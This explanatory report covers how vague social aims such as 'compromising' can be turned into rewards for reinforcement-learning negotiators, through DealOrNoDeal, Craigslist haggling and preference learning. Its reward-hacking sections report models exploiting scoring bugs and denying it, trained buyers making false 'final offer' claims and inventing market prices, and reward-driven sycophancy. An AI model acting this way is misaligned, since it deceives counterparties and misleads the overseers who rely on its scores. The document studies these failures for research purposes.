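# Specifying vague social behaviour for reinforcement learning agents through language and examples

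## Vague objectives, rewards and the meaning of "compromising"

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a piece of software, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The method suits tasks with a score that is easy to compute, such as winning a board game. Social behaviour rarely has such a score. People who want an agent to bargain, share or converse on their behalf ask for one that is "fair", "considerate" or "compromising". Many of them could recognise this behaviour but could not write a formula that rewards it. Researchers have tried several ways to turn ordinary language or examples into a numerical reward.

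### How a reward shapes behaviour

At each step of training, the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a new state and a reward, a number that the reward function assigns to what it did. In a negotiation over a few objects, the state might include the agent's own valuation of the objects and all the offers so far, and the actions might be to propose a division, accept one or leave without a deal. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability that it takes action a in state s.

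A concession in the second round may pay off only in the sixth, so the agent has to look further than the next reward. It maximises the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.95, and the agent can take 7 points now or hold out for 8 points four steps later. The later 8 points count as 8 × 0.95⁴, or about 6.5, so the agent does better by settling for 7. An observer might call such an agent accommodating, though it settles because of the value of γ.

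Policy-gradient methods are a common family of algorithms for raising the return. They play out a complete episode (here, one negotiation) and compare its return with the recent average. If the return was above average, the algorithm makes the actions in that episode more probable; if it was below, less probable. Over thousands of episodes, the useful actions become more probable than those that merely occurred in the same episodes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a long interaction contributed to its outcome.

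Suppose an agent finishes two negotiations of the same length with 8 points in each. In one it gave ground when its partner explained a need, and in the other it repeated a demand until the partner tired. If the reward function counts only points, both episodes earn the same return, so training reinforces both ways of behaving equally. The agent will stay courteous only if courtesy happens to earn points, or if it was courteous to begin with and behaving differently would not earn more.

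### Objectives that people can name but not write down

A vague objective is a behaviour that people can recognise and name but cannot readily define by a formula. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with salary negotiations in *Reward Design with Language Models*. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent to represent her, while a new employee hoping for a good relationship with the company may want a more versatile one. In their pilot study, ten people chose a style for a negotiating agent, and their answers included "considerate" and "compromising".

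A person can convey a vague objective by describing it in a word, a sentence or a list of criteria. This takes minutes, but the result depends on how someone or something else interprets the description. The person can also compare two samples of behaviour and pick the better one. Each comparison is easy and requires less skill with language, but making hundreds of them is tedious. A third option is to label a few examples as showing the behaviour or not, perhaps with a sentence explaining why. This is also quick if the person can find examples that make the distinction clear.

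None of these is a reward yet. Each training episode needs a number, and training may run through thousands of episodes, most of which no person will look at. Instead of a person, the number has to come from a hand-written formula, a reward model (a model trained to predict the score or preference a judge would give) or a language model that is given a record of the episode and outputs whether it meets the objective.

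### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a computable signal used in place of what the person wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without producing the behaviour it is meant to represent. For instance, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

Researchers draw the boundary of the term in different places. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They write R for the true reward and R̃ for the imperfect proxy, and speak of hacking when optimising R̃ leads to poor performance on R. How poor is poor enough? *Correlated Proxies* (2024) fixes the threshold by reference to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. If J(π, R) is the true return that a policy π can expect, then a policy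 optimised for the proxy is hacking when

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In the traffic case, the true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, so a policy meets the definition if it scores well on a proxy while total commuting time is longer than under human drivers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, uses the term more widely, for any policy that improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts. This includes neglect of unmeasured qualities and does not assume a malicious agent. A negotiator that wins more points and becomes curt, but still does better overall than the policy it started from, does not count as hacking under the traffic definition but may well count under the survey's.

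The problem has persisted as models have become better at understanding requests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reports that models from several developers reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. When asked about it, the same models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it. A system may likewise be able to explain what "considerate" means and still not act considerately if some other behaviour earned the reward. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself encourages such exploitation. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, cites a test of tool use in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and its relative R1-Zero, tuned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls the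 comparison suggestive, which seems right because it covers only one pair of models.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, counts verbosity and sycophancy among the forms that reward hacking takes in language models. These are closer to bad manners than broken scoring code is. An agent might learn something close to sycophancy if its proxy for consideration were how pleased the other party sounded.

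Both formal definitions contain the term R. In the traffic example, R is commuting time, which is easy to measure. Nobody has written down R for "compromising", which is why the person used a description or examples instead. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as compromising before anyone can tell whether an agent has cheated at it, and this is hard even in a very small game.

### The rules of DealOrNoDeal

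Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built the game for *Deal or No Deal?* to study negotiation in natural language. Two players see the same pool of books, hats and balls, five to seven items in all, and have to agree on who takes what. Each player has a private value for each type of item and cannot see the other's values. Values are set so that the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both, so the two can never both score 10. If they fail to agree, or if they report different versions of the deal at the end, both get nothing.

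In the version that Kwon and colleagues use, players exchange simple moves instead of writing sentences. They can propose a division, insist on one, agree, disagree or end the conversation. The points still work the same way.

### One book, one hat and three balls

Kwon and colleagues show several sample negotiations over a pool of one book, one hat and three balls. Alice, the agent in training, values the book at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. Bob, her partner, values the book at 3, the hat at 7 and each ball at 0. There are sixteen ways to divide all the items between them. The table gives Alice's points first and Bob's second.

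| | Alice gets no balls | 1 ball | 2 balls | 3 balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat to Alice, book to Bob | 7–3 | 8–3 | 9–3 | 10–3 |
| Hat and book to Alice | 7–0 | 8–0 | 9–0 | 10–0 |
| Hat and book to Bob | 0–10 | 1–10 | 2–10 | 3–10 |
| Hat to Bob, book to Alice | 0–7 | 1–7 | 2–7 | 3–7 |

Alice has no use for the book and Bob has no use for the balls, so the dispute is over the hat, which is worth 7 to each of them and which they cannot split.

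Under an obvious reading of "compromising", both players should receive equal rewards, but no cell in the table satisfies this equality criterion. The only equal result in this game is 0–0, which the players reach by failing to agree. An agent rewarded only for equality could therefore earn its reward here only by preventing an agreement, which hardly anyone would call a compromise.

One could relax the demand and ask for the smallest gap. That gap is four points, in the divisions 7–3 and 3–7, and both are wasteful. In 7–3, Bob holds three balls he does not want. If he gave them to Alice, she would have 10 points and he would still have 3. In 3–7, Alice likewise holds a book that she does not want and that is worth three points to Bob.

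Total welfare avoids the waste, since it selects the outcomes with the greatest sum of rewards. The highest sum is 13, and again two divisions reach it, 10–3 and 3–10. They are also the only Pareto-optimal divisions in the table, meaning that neither player's score can rise without the other's falling. In the human negotiations that Lewis and colleagues collected, about 77% of the agreed deals were Pareto-optimal. But a 10–3 division gives one player everything she could want, and an observer who saw only the scores might think the other player had been badly beaten.

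Perhaps "compromising" means protecting whoever does worse. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, selects the outcomes that maximise the minimum reward any player receives. In this pool the highest possible minimum is 3, because a player needs the hat to get more than that and only one player can have it. Six divisions meet the criterion: 7–3, 8–3, 9–3, 10–3, 3–7 and 3–10. A reward based on it would treat all six as equally good. Using total welfare as a tie-breaker leaves 10–3 and 3–10, so the choice again depends on who gets the hat.

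The economists Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, define a compromise between two parties as the outcome that maximises the smaller of their two utilities. They insist that any such theory first needs a way to compare one party's gains with the other's. In DealOrNoDeal the pool is worth 10 points to each player, but that is a rule of the game and doesn't guarantee that a point means as much to Bob as to Alice. Echenique and Núñez instead measure an outcome's worth to a person by the share of all possible outcomes that the person ranks no higher. Their theory assumes a continuous range of outcomes, so applying it to sixteen divisions is only a rough exercise. The same six divisions come out on top, but the change of scale alone breaks the tie for the smallest gap in Alice's favour and gives her the hat. In the 7–3 division, Alice's points match or beat what she gets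 in ten of the sixteen divisions and Bob's match or beat what he gets in eight, a gap of two. In 3–7 the counts are eight for her and twelve for him, a gap of four.

A couple dividing the same objects might toss a coin for the hat. Each would then expect 6.5 points, with nothing wasted, and many people would find this the most natural compromise. An agent could do something similar by taking the hat in half of its negotiations and yielding it in the rest. A reward function that scores each negotiation separately would not capture this pattern, because each one would still end 10–3 or 3–10.

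All these readings concern the final division, but in ordinary use "compromising" describes conduct at least as often. The Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument, a standard scheme in conflict research, classifies people by how hard they press their own concerns and how far they try to meet other people's. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a competing person as high on the first scale and low on the second, an accommodating person as the reverse, and a compromising person as moderate on both, seeking middle ground through mutual concession. This middle position does not carry over to the scores. Kwon and colleagues call Alice "competitive" if she gets more points than Bob and a "push-over" if she gets fewer. By those definitions, she is competitive in eight of the table's divisions and a push-over in the other eight.

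Suppose instead that the reward goes to conduct, such as conceding step by step. Alice might open by demanding everything and then give Bob the book, which is worth nothing to her, for a 10–3 deal. She might then give up the balls one at a time and end at 7–3, losing three points without benefiting Bob. Or she might keep the balls and give up the hat after a long exchange, which leads to 3–10. She makes concessions in all three cases, so rewarding concessions does not determine the result. Kwon and colleagues define a "versatile" negotiator as one who does not repeat an offer, and that rule does not determine the result either. In their sample of that style, Alice varies her offers and settles for the book and two balls. She gets 2 points and Bob gets 7, although 3–10 was available and would have been better for both.

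Lewis and colleagues use "compromise" in more than one sense. They treat it as a weakness when they complain that agents trained to imitate people were "overly willing to compromise". They also present a dialogue as a plain example of a model compromising, in which the agent takes three hats and a ball for 7 points and its human partner takes three books for 6. That deal has the highest total, the smallest gap and the highest minimum possible in that pool, so the example doesn't show which of these the word refers to. Elsewhere they put "compromise" in quotation marks. An agent that valued only the hats began by asking for the books as well. When the human refused, it gave up the books, took both hats and scored a full 10, against 6 for the human. Lewis and colleagues class this as deception, because the agent had feigned interest in the books so that it could concede them. Yet by total welfare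 and by Rawlsian fairness it was the best deal the pool allowed. It would have scored well under a reward for the outcome or a reward for visible concessions. Only a judge who knew the agent's private values, and who thought compromising required a real sacrifice, would have marked it down.

The word "compromising" on its own therefore doesn't define a reward that a training algorithm can maximise. Before Alice can earn a reward for compromising, a person, or a model acting for them, has to specify whether the word refers to the deal or to the way she reaches it, and which deals or moves qualify.

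## Negotiators rewarded only for the deal they get

A researcher who cannot define "compromising" can instead reward the agent only for its own result. A program can compute this reward, in points or money, at the end of every negotiation. Several groups have trained negotiators this way, and their agents provide a baseline for any attempt to add a vaguer aim.

### Early agents trained for points

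Lewis and colleagues, who built the DealOrNoDeal game, first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. They then had it negotiate against a frozen copy of itself and reinforced the words that led to good scores. The reward r was the agent's own score in the game. A word at position t in a dialogue of length T received the credit

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) (r − μ),

where μ is the running average of earlier scores and the discount rate γ is 0.95, so the late words counted most. The partner's points do not appear in the formula.

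The strongest version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply and choosing the reply with the highest expected score. Against the frozen imitator, it averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2 and closed 94% of its negotiations. People were less willing to accept its hard bargaining, and the trained planner reached a deal with only 57.2% of its human partners, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent. It averaged 8.0 points on completed deals versus the imitation agent's 6.2, but when failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.6 to the imitation agent's 4.7. The human partners' average fell from 5.8 with the imitation agent to about 4 with the planner.

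He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, turned to haggling over second-hand goods from Craigslist. They split the agent in two: one component chose a coarse move, such as proposing $50, and another put the move into English. If L is the listing price, G the buyer's private target and M the midpoint between them, a sale at price P gives

u_seller = (P − M) / (L − M) and u_buyer = −u_seller.

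They trained some agents to maximise their own utility and others on a hand-written fairness reward, which is highest when the two utilities are equal (in effect, −|u_seller − u_buyer|). For an item listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $209, only a price of $242 is perfectly fair. The formula treats the listing price and the target as equally reasonable claims, so a seller could raise the "fair" price to $272 just by listing the same item at $335.

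People chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. Agents trained by reinforcement to choose moves did better than agents trained by reinforcement word by word, whose language became repetitive. The ratings are weak evidence about the fairness reward, since a partner can seem human and still drive an unfair bargain.

### A buyer that earns reward for every dollar it saves

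Language models have since made fluent conversation easy to obtain, and recent work starts from models that talk well and bargain badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer from Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on 802 real products from Amazon. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the simulator stopped it from selling below cost. Each side knew only its own limit. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the buyer's reward is

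R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer earns 0 for a price of $50, 0.5 for $40, which many people would call a compromise, and 0.95 for $31. Failing to reach a deal earns 0. If the seller's cost exceeds the budget, any completed deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away. If the buyer offers more than its budget, it scores −1 and the negotiation ends.

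The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same task. In each iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and training made an attempt more probable if it did better than the other seven. The 60 iterations included about 30,700 negotiations of at most six rounds each. Liu and colleagues divide the changes in the buyer's behaviour into four phases.

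In the first twelve iterations, the buyer learned to make lower opening offers, which brought lower prices. The untrained model had opened close to its own budget. From iteration 12 to 20, the buyer opened lower than the seller would tolerate, argued for many turns and often ended without a deal. Total reward stopped rising because a few very cheap deals offset a growing number of negotiations that earned nothing. Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and agreements recovered. From iteration 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible still ended in one.

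The buyer's concessions in the third phase can be explained entirely by its average reward. Suppose it can insist on $31 and succeed two times in five, or settle for $40 every time. Insisting earns an average reward of 0.38 and settling earns 0.5, so it settles. If it later finds a way to get $31 three times in five, insisting earns 0.57 and the reward no longer favours conceding.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to persuasion, but their evidence is indirect. They print two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and told the seller it could "go no higher". The seller accepted, and the reward was 0.79. The buyer's claim was false, since it had $26 left, but the reward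 formula does not penalise false statements. It is also unclear how much the buyer's wording achieved. The seller had already named $30 as its floor after the first offer, and the buyer's opening message, which pleaded a tight budget and offered $10, closely follows the sample reply in its instructions. Better-chosen offers might explain much of what looks like persuasion, and the study does not test the wording separately from the prices.

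Training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.0126 to 0.7664 on 128 products held out from training. The deal rate rose from 73% to 92%, and the buyer's share of the available savings on completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. Offers above budget fell from about 10% to 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted to bargain with extended reasoning but not trained for it, earned 0.4021 against the same seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.408, more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as the buyer in that setting, but it closed only 75% of its negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

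In one robustness test, Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to act sad and desperate and to beg for a better price. The trained buyer took 70% of the available savings on the deals it closed, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. The researchers call other models' softness towards this seller "artificial empathy" and count it as a weakness. It is one for a user who wants to pay as little as possible, but a user who had asked for a considerate buyer might prefer the softer response.

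### Who pays for the seller's gain

When two parties negotiate only a price, every dollar one side saves comes from the other. Contracts with several terms also allow trades that help both. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to bargain over contracts with seven to ten terms. The parties' interests were directly opposed on some terms, while on others each party had its own preferred option and its own weight for that option, so each could concede on the terms it cared less about.

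Their reward is

r = U − 0.05 × (share of malformed turns) − 0.05 × (overrun),

where U runs from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and is −0.3 if there is no deal. The overrun starts at 0 after nine rounds and reaches 1 at the limit of twelve. The buyer's utility is absent.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, and tested each seller in the same 1,152 negotiations. These covered 64 sets of private preferences in each of nine kinds of deal, against two buyer models not used in training. With one learning rate for all sizes, the gain over the untrained model rose from +0.001 for the model with 2.3 billion parameters to +0.078 for the one with 31 billion. These results do not establish that larger models gain more, because each size was trained only once and the two smaller models have a different architecture. The learning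 rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, also mattered a great deal. At three times the original rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained +0.089, the largest gain of the four.

The simulator stores both parties' preferences, so the researchers could also work out where the gains came from. The table covers negotiations that both the trained and the untrained seller closed. The seller's column is the sum of the changes on the two kinds of term, with small mismatches due to rounding.

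| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | original | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 4.5 billion | tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | original | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 12 billion | tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | original | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion | tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

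At the original rate, the two largest sellers took about nine-tenths of their gain from the buyer, and joint welfare did not detectably change. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was about half the seller's gain, and the deals became more valuable overall. The smallest seller in the table improved its result at the original rate with no measurable loss to the buyer. All of them were trained with the same reward formula, which gives equal credit for a point taken from the buyer and a point created by a better trade. Whether training produces a seller that takes more from the buyer or one that finds better trades therefore depends on the model and the training settings.

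The larger sellers also became more assertive in their first message. The untrained models named at least one contract term there in 0.4% to 26% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, the 12-billion seller did so in 76.6% and the 31-billion seller in 99.7%, and they typically named more than six terms. If the buyer had accepted these opening offers, the sellers would have scored about 0.75. The deals they reached were worth about 0.13 less. The assertive openings may not explain the gain from training, however, because the 4.5-billion seller with the largest improvement opened with terms in only 20.7% of negotiations.

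### Larger concessions from lower openings

A first offer that leaves room for retreat makes it harder to judge conduct by the concessions that follow. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small Qwen model in six settings, including DealOrNoDeal, Craigslist haggling, job interviews and the scheduling of meetings. In the Craigslist setting they measured each of the buyer's offers as a fraction of the gap between its target and the listing price. Applied to an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, their averages correspond to these offers:

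| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| Trained | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The untrained buyer raises its offer by $27 and the trained buyer by $99. A reward for visible concessions would score the trained buyer higher, even though its final offer is $29 lower. In an actual negotiation over an item with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, refused $250 and bought at $190.

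Applied directly to the small model, reinforcement learning failed to improve Craigslist bargaining. Hua and colleagues first had to train the model on examples of better bargaining, and most of the drop in the opening offer came from that imitation. The outcome reward then made the buyer open slightly lower still, yield more slowly and commit itself more firmly. Phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose from 3% of its Craigslist messages to 13.3% by one of the researchers' counts and 23% by another. In job interviews they rose from 2% to 43%, but in DealOrNoDeal the trained model used them no more often than the untrained one.

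In a game about dividing camping supplies, the agents became both more polite and firmer. Polite messages rose from 16% to 59%, and firm ones rose from 1% to 11%. Hua and colleagues call this result "polite commitment". A judge who looked for good manners would approve of these agents regardless of the division they insisted on.

The buyer became less honest in the Craigslist setting. After the imitation stage, almost 30% of its messages appealed to market prices or comparable items, up from 3.7%. The simulator does not give the buyer this information, so the buyer made some of these references up. Hua and colleagues list this bluffing as a limitation. A reward computed from the final price cannot correct it, because a sale at $190 earns the same reward whether or not the buyer told the truth.

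Fairness has a secondary role in their reward for three of the six settings. In DealOrNoDeal, for instance, they look for divisions that waste nothing and in which neither player would rather have the other's share. The agent's best result among these becomes a reference point, and an S-shaped curve that is steepest there converts points into reward. If the reference is 6 points out of 10, a result of 6 earns about 0.54, a result of 8 earns 0.82 and a result of 10 earns 1. The reward keeps rising past the reference, so the agent always gains by getting more than the fair division gives it. In the example of one book, one hat and three balls, no division meets both conditions. The fallback rule chooses the division with the least envy among those that waste nothing, but 10–3 and 3–10 tie, which leaves open who gets the hat.

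### How much a failed negotiation should cost

Each of these rewards must also score a failure to agree, and that score affects how accommodating the agent becomes. Suppose a partner offers a deal worth 0.5, and the agent thinks it has a 70% chance of getting 0.8 by holding out. If failure scores 0, as in Liu and colleagues' formula, holding out is worth 0.56 on average and the agent should refuse. If failure scores −0.3, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's, holding out is worth 0.47 and the agent should accept. An observer might describe the second agent as more willing to compromise, although the two differ only in the penalty for failure.

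Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran into this trade-off when they trained two Qwen models to bargain over prices. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus (the gap between the buyer's and the seller's limits), but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deal rate but lost some of the surplus. In their summary, imitation taught the models to "hold out for good terms" and reinforcement learning taught them to "close the deal". They blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a losing one. This distinction comes up often, because no price suits both sides in roughly a third of their scenarios.

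The smallest seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained at the original learning rate showed the opposite pattern. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9% while its utility per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496, and the two changes cancelled out. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained improved on both measures, at least against the kind of seller it had practised on. Their formula gives 0 for walking away from an impossible bargain and less than 0 for an overpriced deal. In impossible bargains, the buyer's average reward rose from −0.438 towards zero.

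### The case for counting only the outcome

A reward based on points or money is easy to check, because anyone with the final price and the two limits can recompute it. No language model or human rater has to judge the behaviour, so an agent cannot raise its score by sounding fair. Calculating the reward also takes almost no resources, which matters when training involves tens of thousands of negotiations.

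Such rewards also correct a fault in models trained to be helpful, which often make poor representatives. Before training, the buyer that Hua and colleagues studied revealed its maximum price or its budget in 62% of its opening messages in one marketplace. Training almost eliminated this. Conceding quickly doesn't reliably secure an agreement either. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models of 2025. The buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini-2.5-Flash, captured the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%). The same model did respectably as a seller, so the finding applies only to buyers.

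Even without a judge, an agent can exploit its training partner, because the reward depends on how that partner responds. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small seller at ten times the original learning rate, against buyers from OpenAI's GPT family. Its average score rose by 0.050. Almost all of that came from negotiations with another GPT model, where it gained 0.112. Against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, its score changed by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and when it failed to reach a deal, it had typically repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve rounds. Lewis and colleagues had found a similar gap between an obliging simulated partner and real people. A negotiator can therefore earn a high and correctly computed score for a habit that works on only one kind of opponent.

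### Fairness and relationships outside the formula

The main objection is that these rewards leave out what many people want from a negotiation. The new employee whom Kwon and colleagues describe has reason to care how the other side feels afterwards, but in all these simulations the parties never meet again, so an agent loses nothing by causing resentment. One could reply that lawyers and estate agents also work for one side, and that deals will be fair if both parties have capable representatives. That reply is weaker when one representative is more capable than the other. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer. When it was the buyer and no price could suit both sides, sellers still agreed to a loss in 5% of negotiations on average, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5%. A buyer rewarded for its own gain would learn to treat these deals as good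 results.

Adding the other party's result to the reward is technically simple, since the simulators already hold both sides' limits or preferences, but a plain weighted sum does not produce a compromise on price. If the agent captures a share s of the surplus and its partner gets 1 − s, a weight w on the partner's share gives

s + w(1 − s) = w + (1 − w)s.

For any w below 1, this reward still rises with s, so the agent does best by taking everything. The weight gives the agent more reason to reach a deal, but no reason to aim for the middle. At w = 1, every price earns the same reward. To make the agent prefer an even split, the reward has to penalise the gap between the two sides, as the fairness formula of He and colleagues does, and someone has to decide which split counts as even. A relationship is harder to include because prices and points don't record it. Researchers who want to reward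 it need a judge of the conversation as well as its outcome.

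## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

A person who cannot define "considerate" can still compare pairs of conversations, and a reward model trained on those choices can score other conversations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing agents several behaviours for which no reward function existed. Chatbot developers later applied the method to conversation, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found that it could train chatbots to flatter users.

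### Two short clips and a choice

The agent begins by acting at random. A program cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or says they cannot tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not judge. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices from what happens in the clips. Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward the model predicts. As its behaviour changes, it produces new clips for the person to judge.

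Christiano and colleagues tried to save the person's time by training three reward models on different samples of the choices and asking the person to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This method was rough, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The method still used ordinary language, because the contractors read a short description of the task before judging the clips. For a simulated robot called Ant, the instructions told them to prioritise standing upright, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on artificial choices computed from the task's official score. The contractors could easily see whether a robot was upright, but if they had been told to prefer the more compromising negotiator, each would have had to decide what "compromising" meant.

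### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

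Suppose R(A) is 3 and R(B) is 2. Since exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 2 is about 7.4, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The chance rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices more probable, and it adjusts them more when the choice was less probable under the model. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked over B, then picking A widens the gap between their rewards in proportion to 0.27, while picking B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments balance out when people pick A in 73% of such pairs.

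Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a rater sometimes makes a mistake even when one clip is far better. With this correction, if the difference in reward is 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the better clip is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%. The predicted chance never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

The formula places all behaviour on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Judgements of negotiations may not fit this pattern. A rater might compare two deals by how they are divided when the divisions differ a lot, and by tone when the divisions are similar. Then no set of scores fits all the choices, and training produces only the closest fit.

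### Backflips and level driving

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that had an official score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were more mixed. In *Qbert* the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

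They then trained agents on behaviours without a score. A one-legged robot, Hopper, learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg after 800. In the driving game *Enduro*, where the score rewards overtaking, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it.

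The evidence for these three behaviours is weaker than for the scored tasks, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching videos. That matters little for a backflip, which anyone can recognise. But if one researcher had taught a negotiator to be "compromising" in this way and then approved of the result, it would show only that the agent had learned that researcher's idea of the word, which other people might not share.

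### Comparisons that stop too early

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Some of the agents that learned *Pong*, a form of table tennis, avoided losing points but did not try to score any. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

In this experiment a program made the choices, always in line with the true score, so human error cannot explain the problem. The early clips came from an agent that played badly, so the reward model learned only part of what the score rewards. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the comparisons had not covered, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable.

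A negotiating agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose people compare conversations by an untrained agent that reveals its budget and never bluffs. None of these conversations contains a false claim about a final offer. If the agent later learns to make such claims, as the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues did, the reward model has no basis for scoring them lower, and might score them higher if raters had liked firm, clear messages.

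Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. In the robotics tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start and the rest as the agent learned. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave new behaviour enough weight.

### What a choice leaves out

A comparison shows which of two behaviours a person prefers, but not why. Suppose a rater reads two negotiations between Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice thanks Bob several times, writes long messages and gives up the hat. In the second, she is brief and keeps it. The rater picks the first because Alice made a real sacrifice, but a rater who liked thanks, long messages or a contented Bob would have made the same choice. If these features usually occur together in the training pairs, a reward model can predict the choices well from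 any of them, and message length is easier to detect than sacrifice.

People's choices also don't show how much each feature matters to them. Suppose 95% of people prefer a reply that includes thanks to the same reply without them, and 73% prefer an honest reply to a false one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives thanks a value of 2.9 and honesty a value of 1. If these values add up, a false reply with thanks scores higher than an honest reply without them, though none of the raters said that thanks matter more. This happens because the formula treats near-unanimous agreement as a large difference in value, even when people's reason for preferring a reply is trivial.

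*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, a conceptual paper from 2026, suggests that confusion also arises because the same reward mixes dissatisfaction with a wrong answer and dissatisfaction with an awkward one. This is plausible, since a low rating looks the same in both cases.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models rely on such features. They used a language model to rewrite replies so that one version had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The amount of a feature had an average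 correlation of −0.12 with people's approval and +0.36 with a reward model's.

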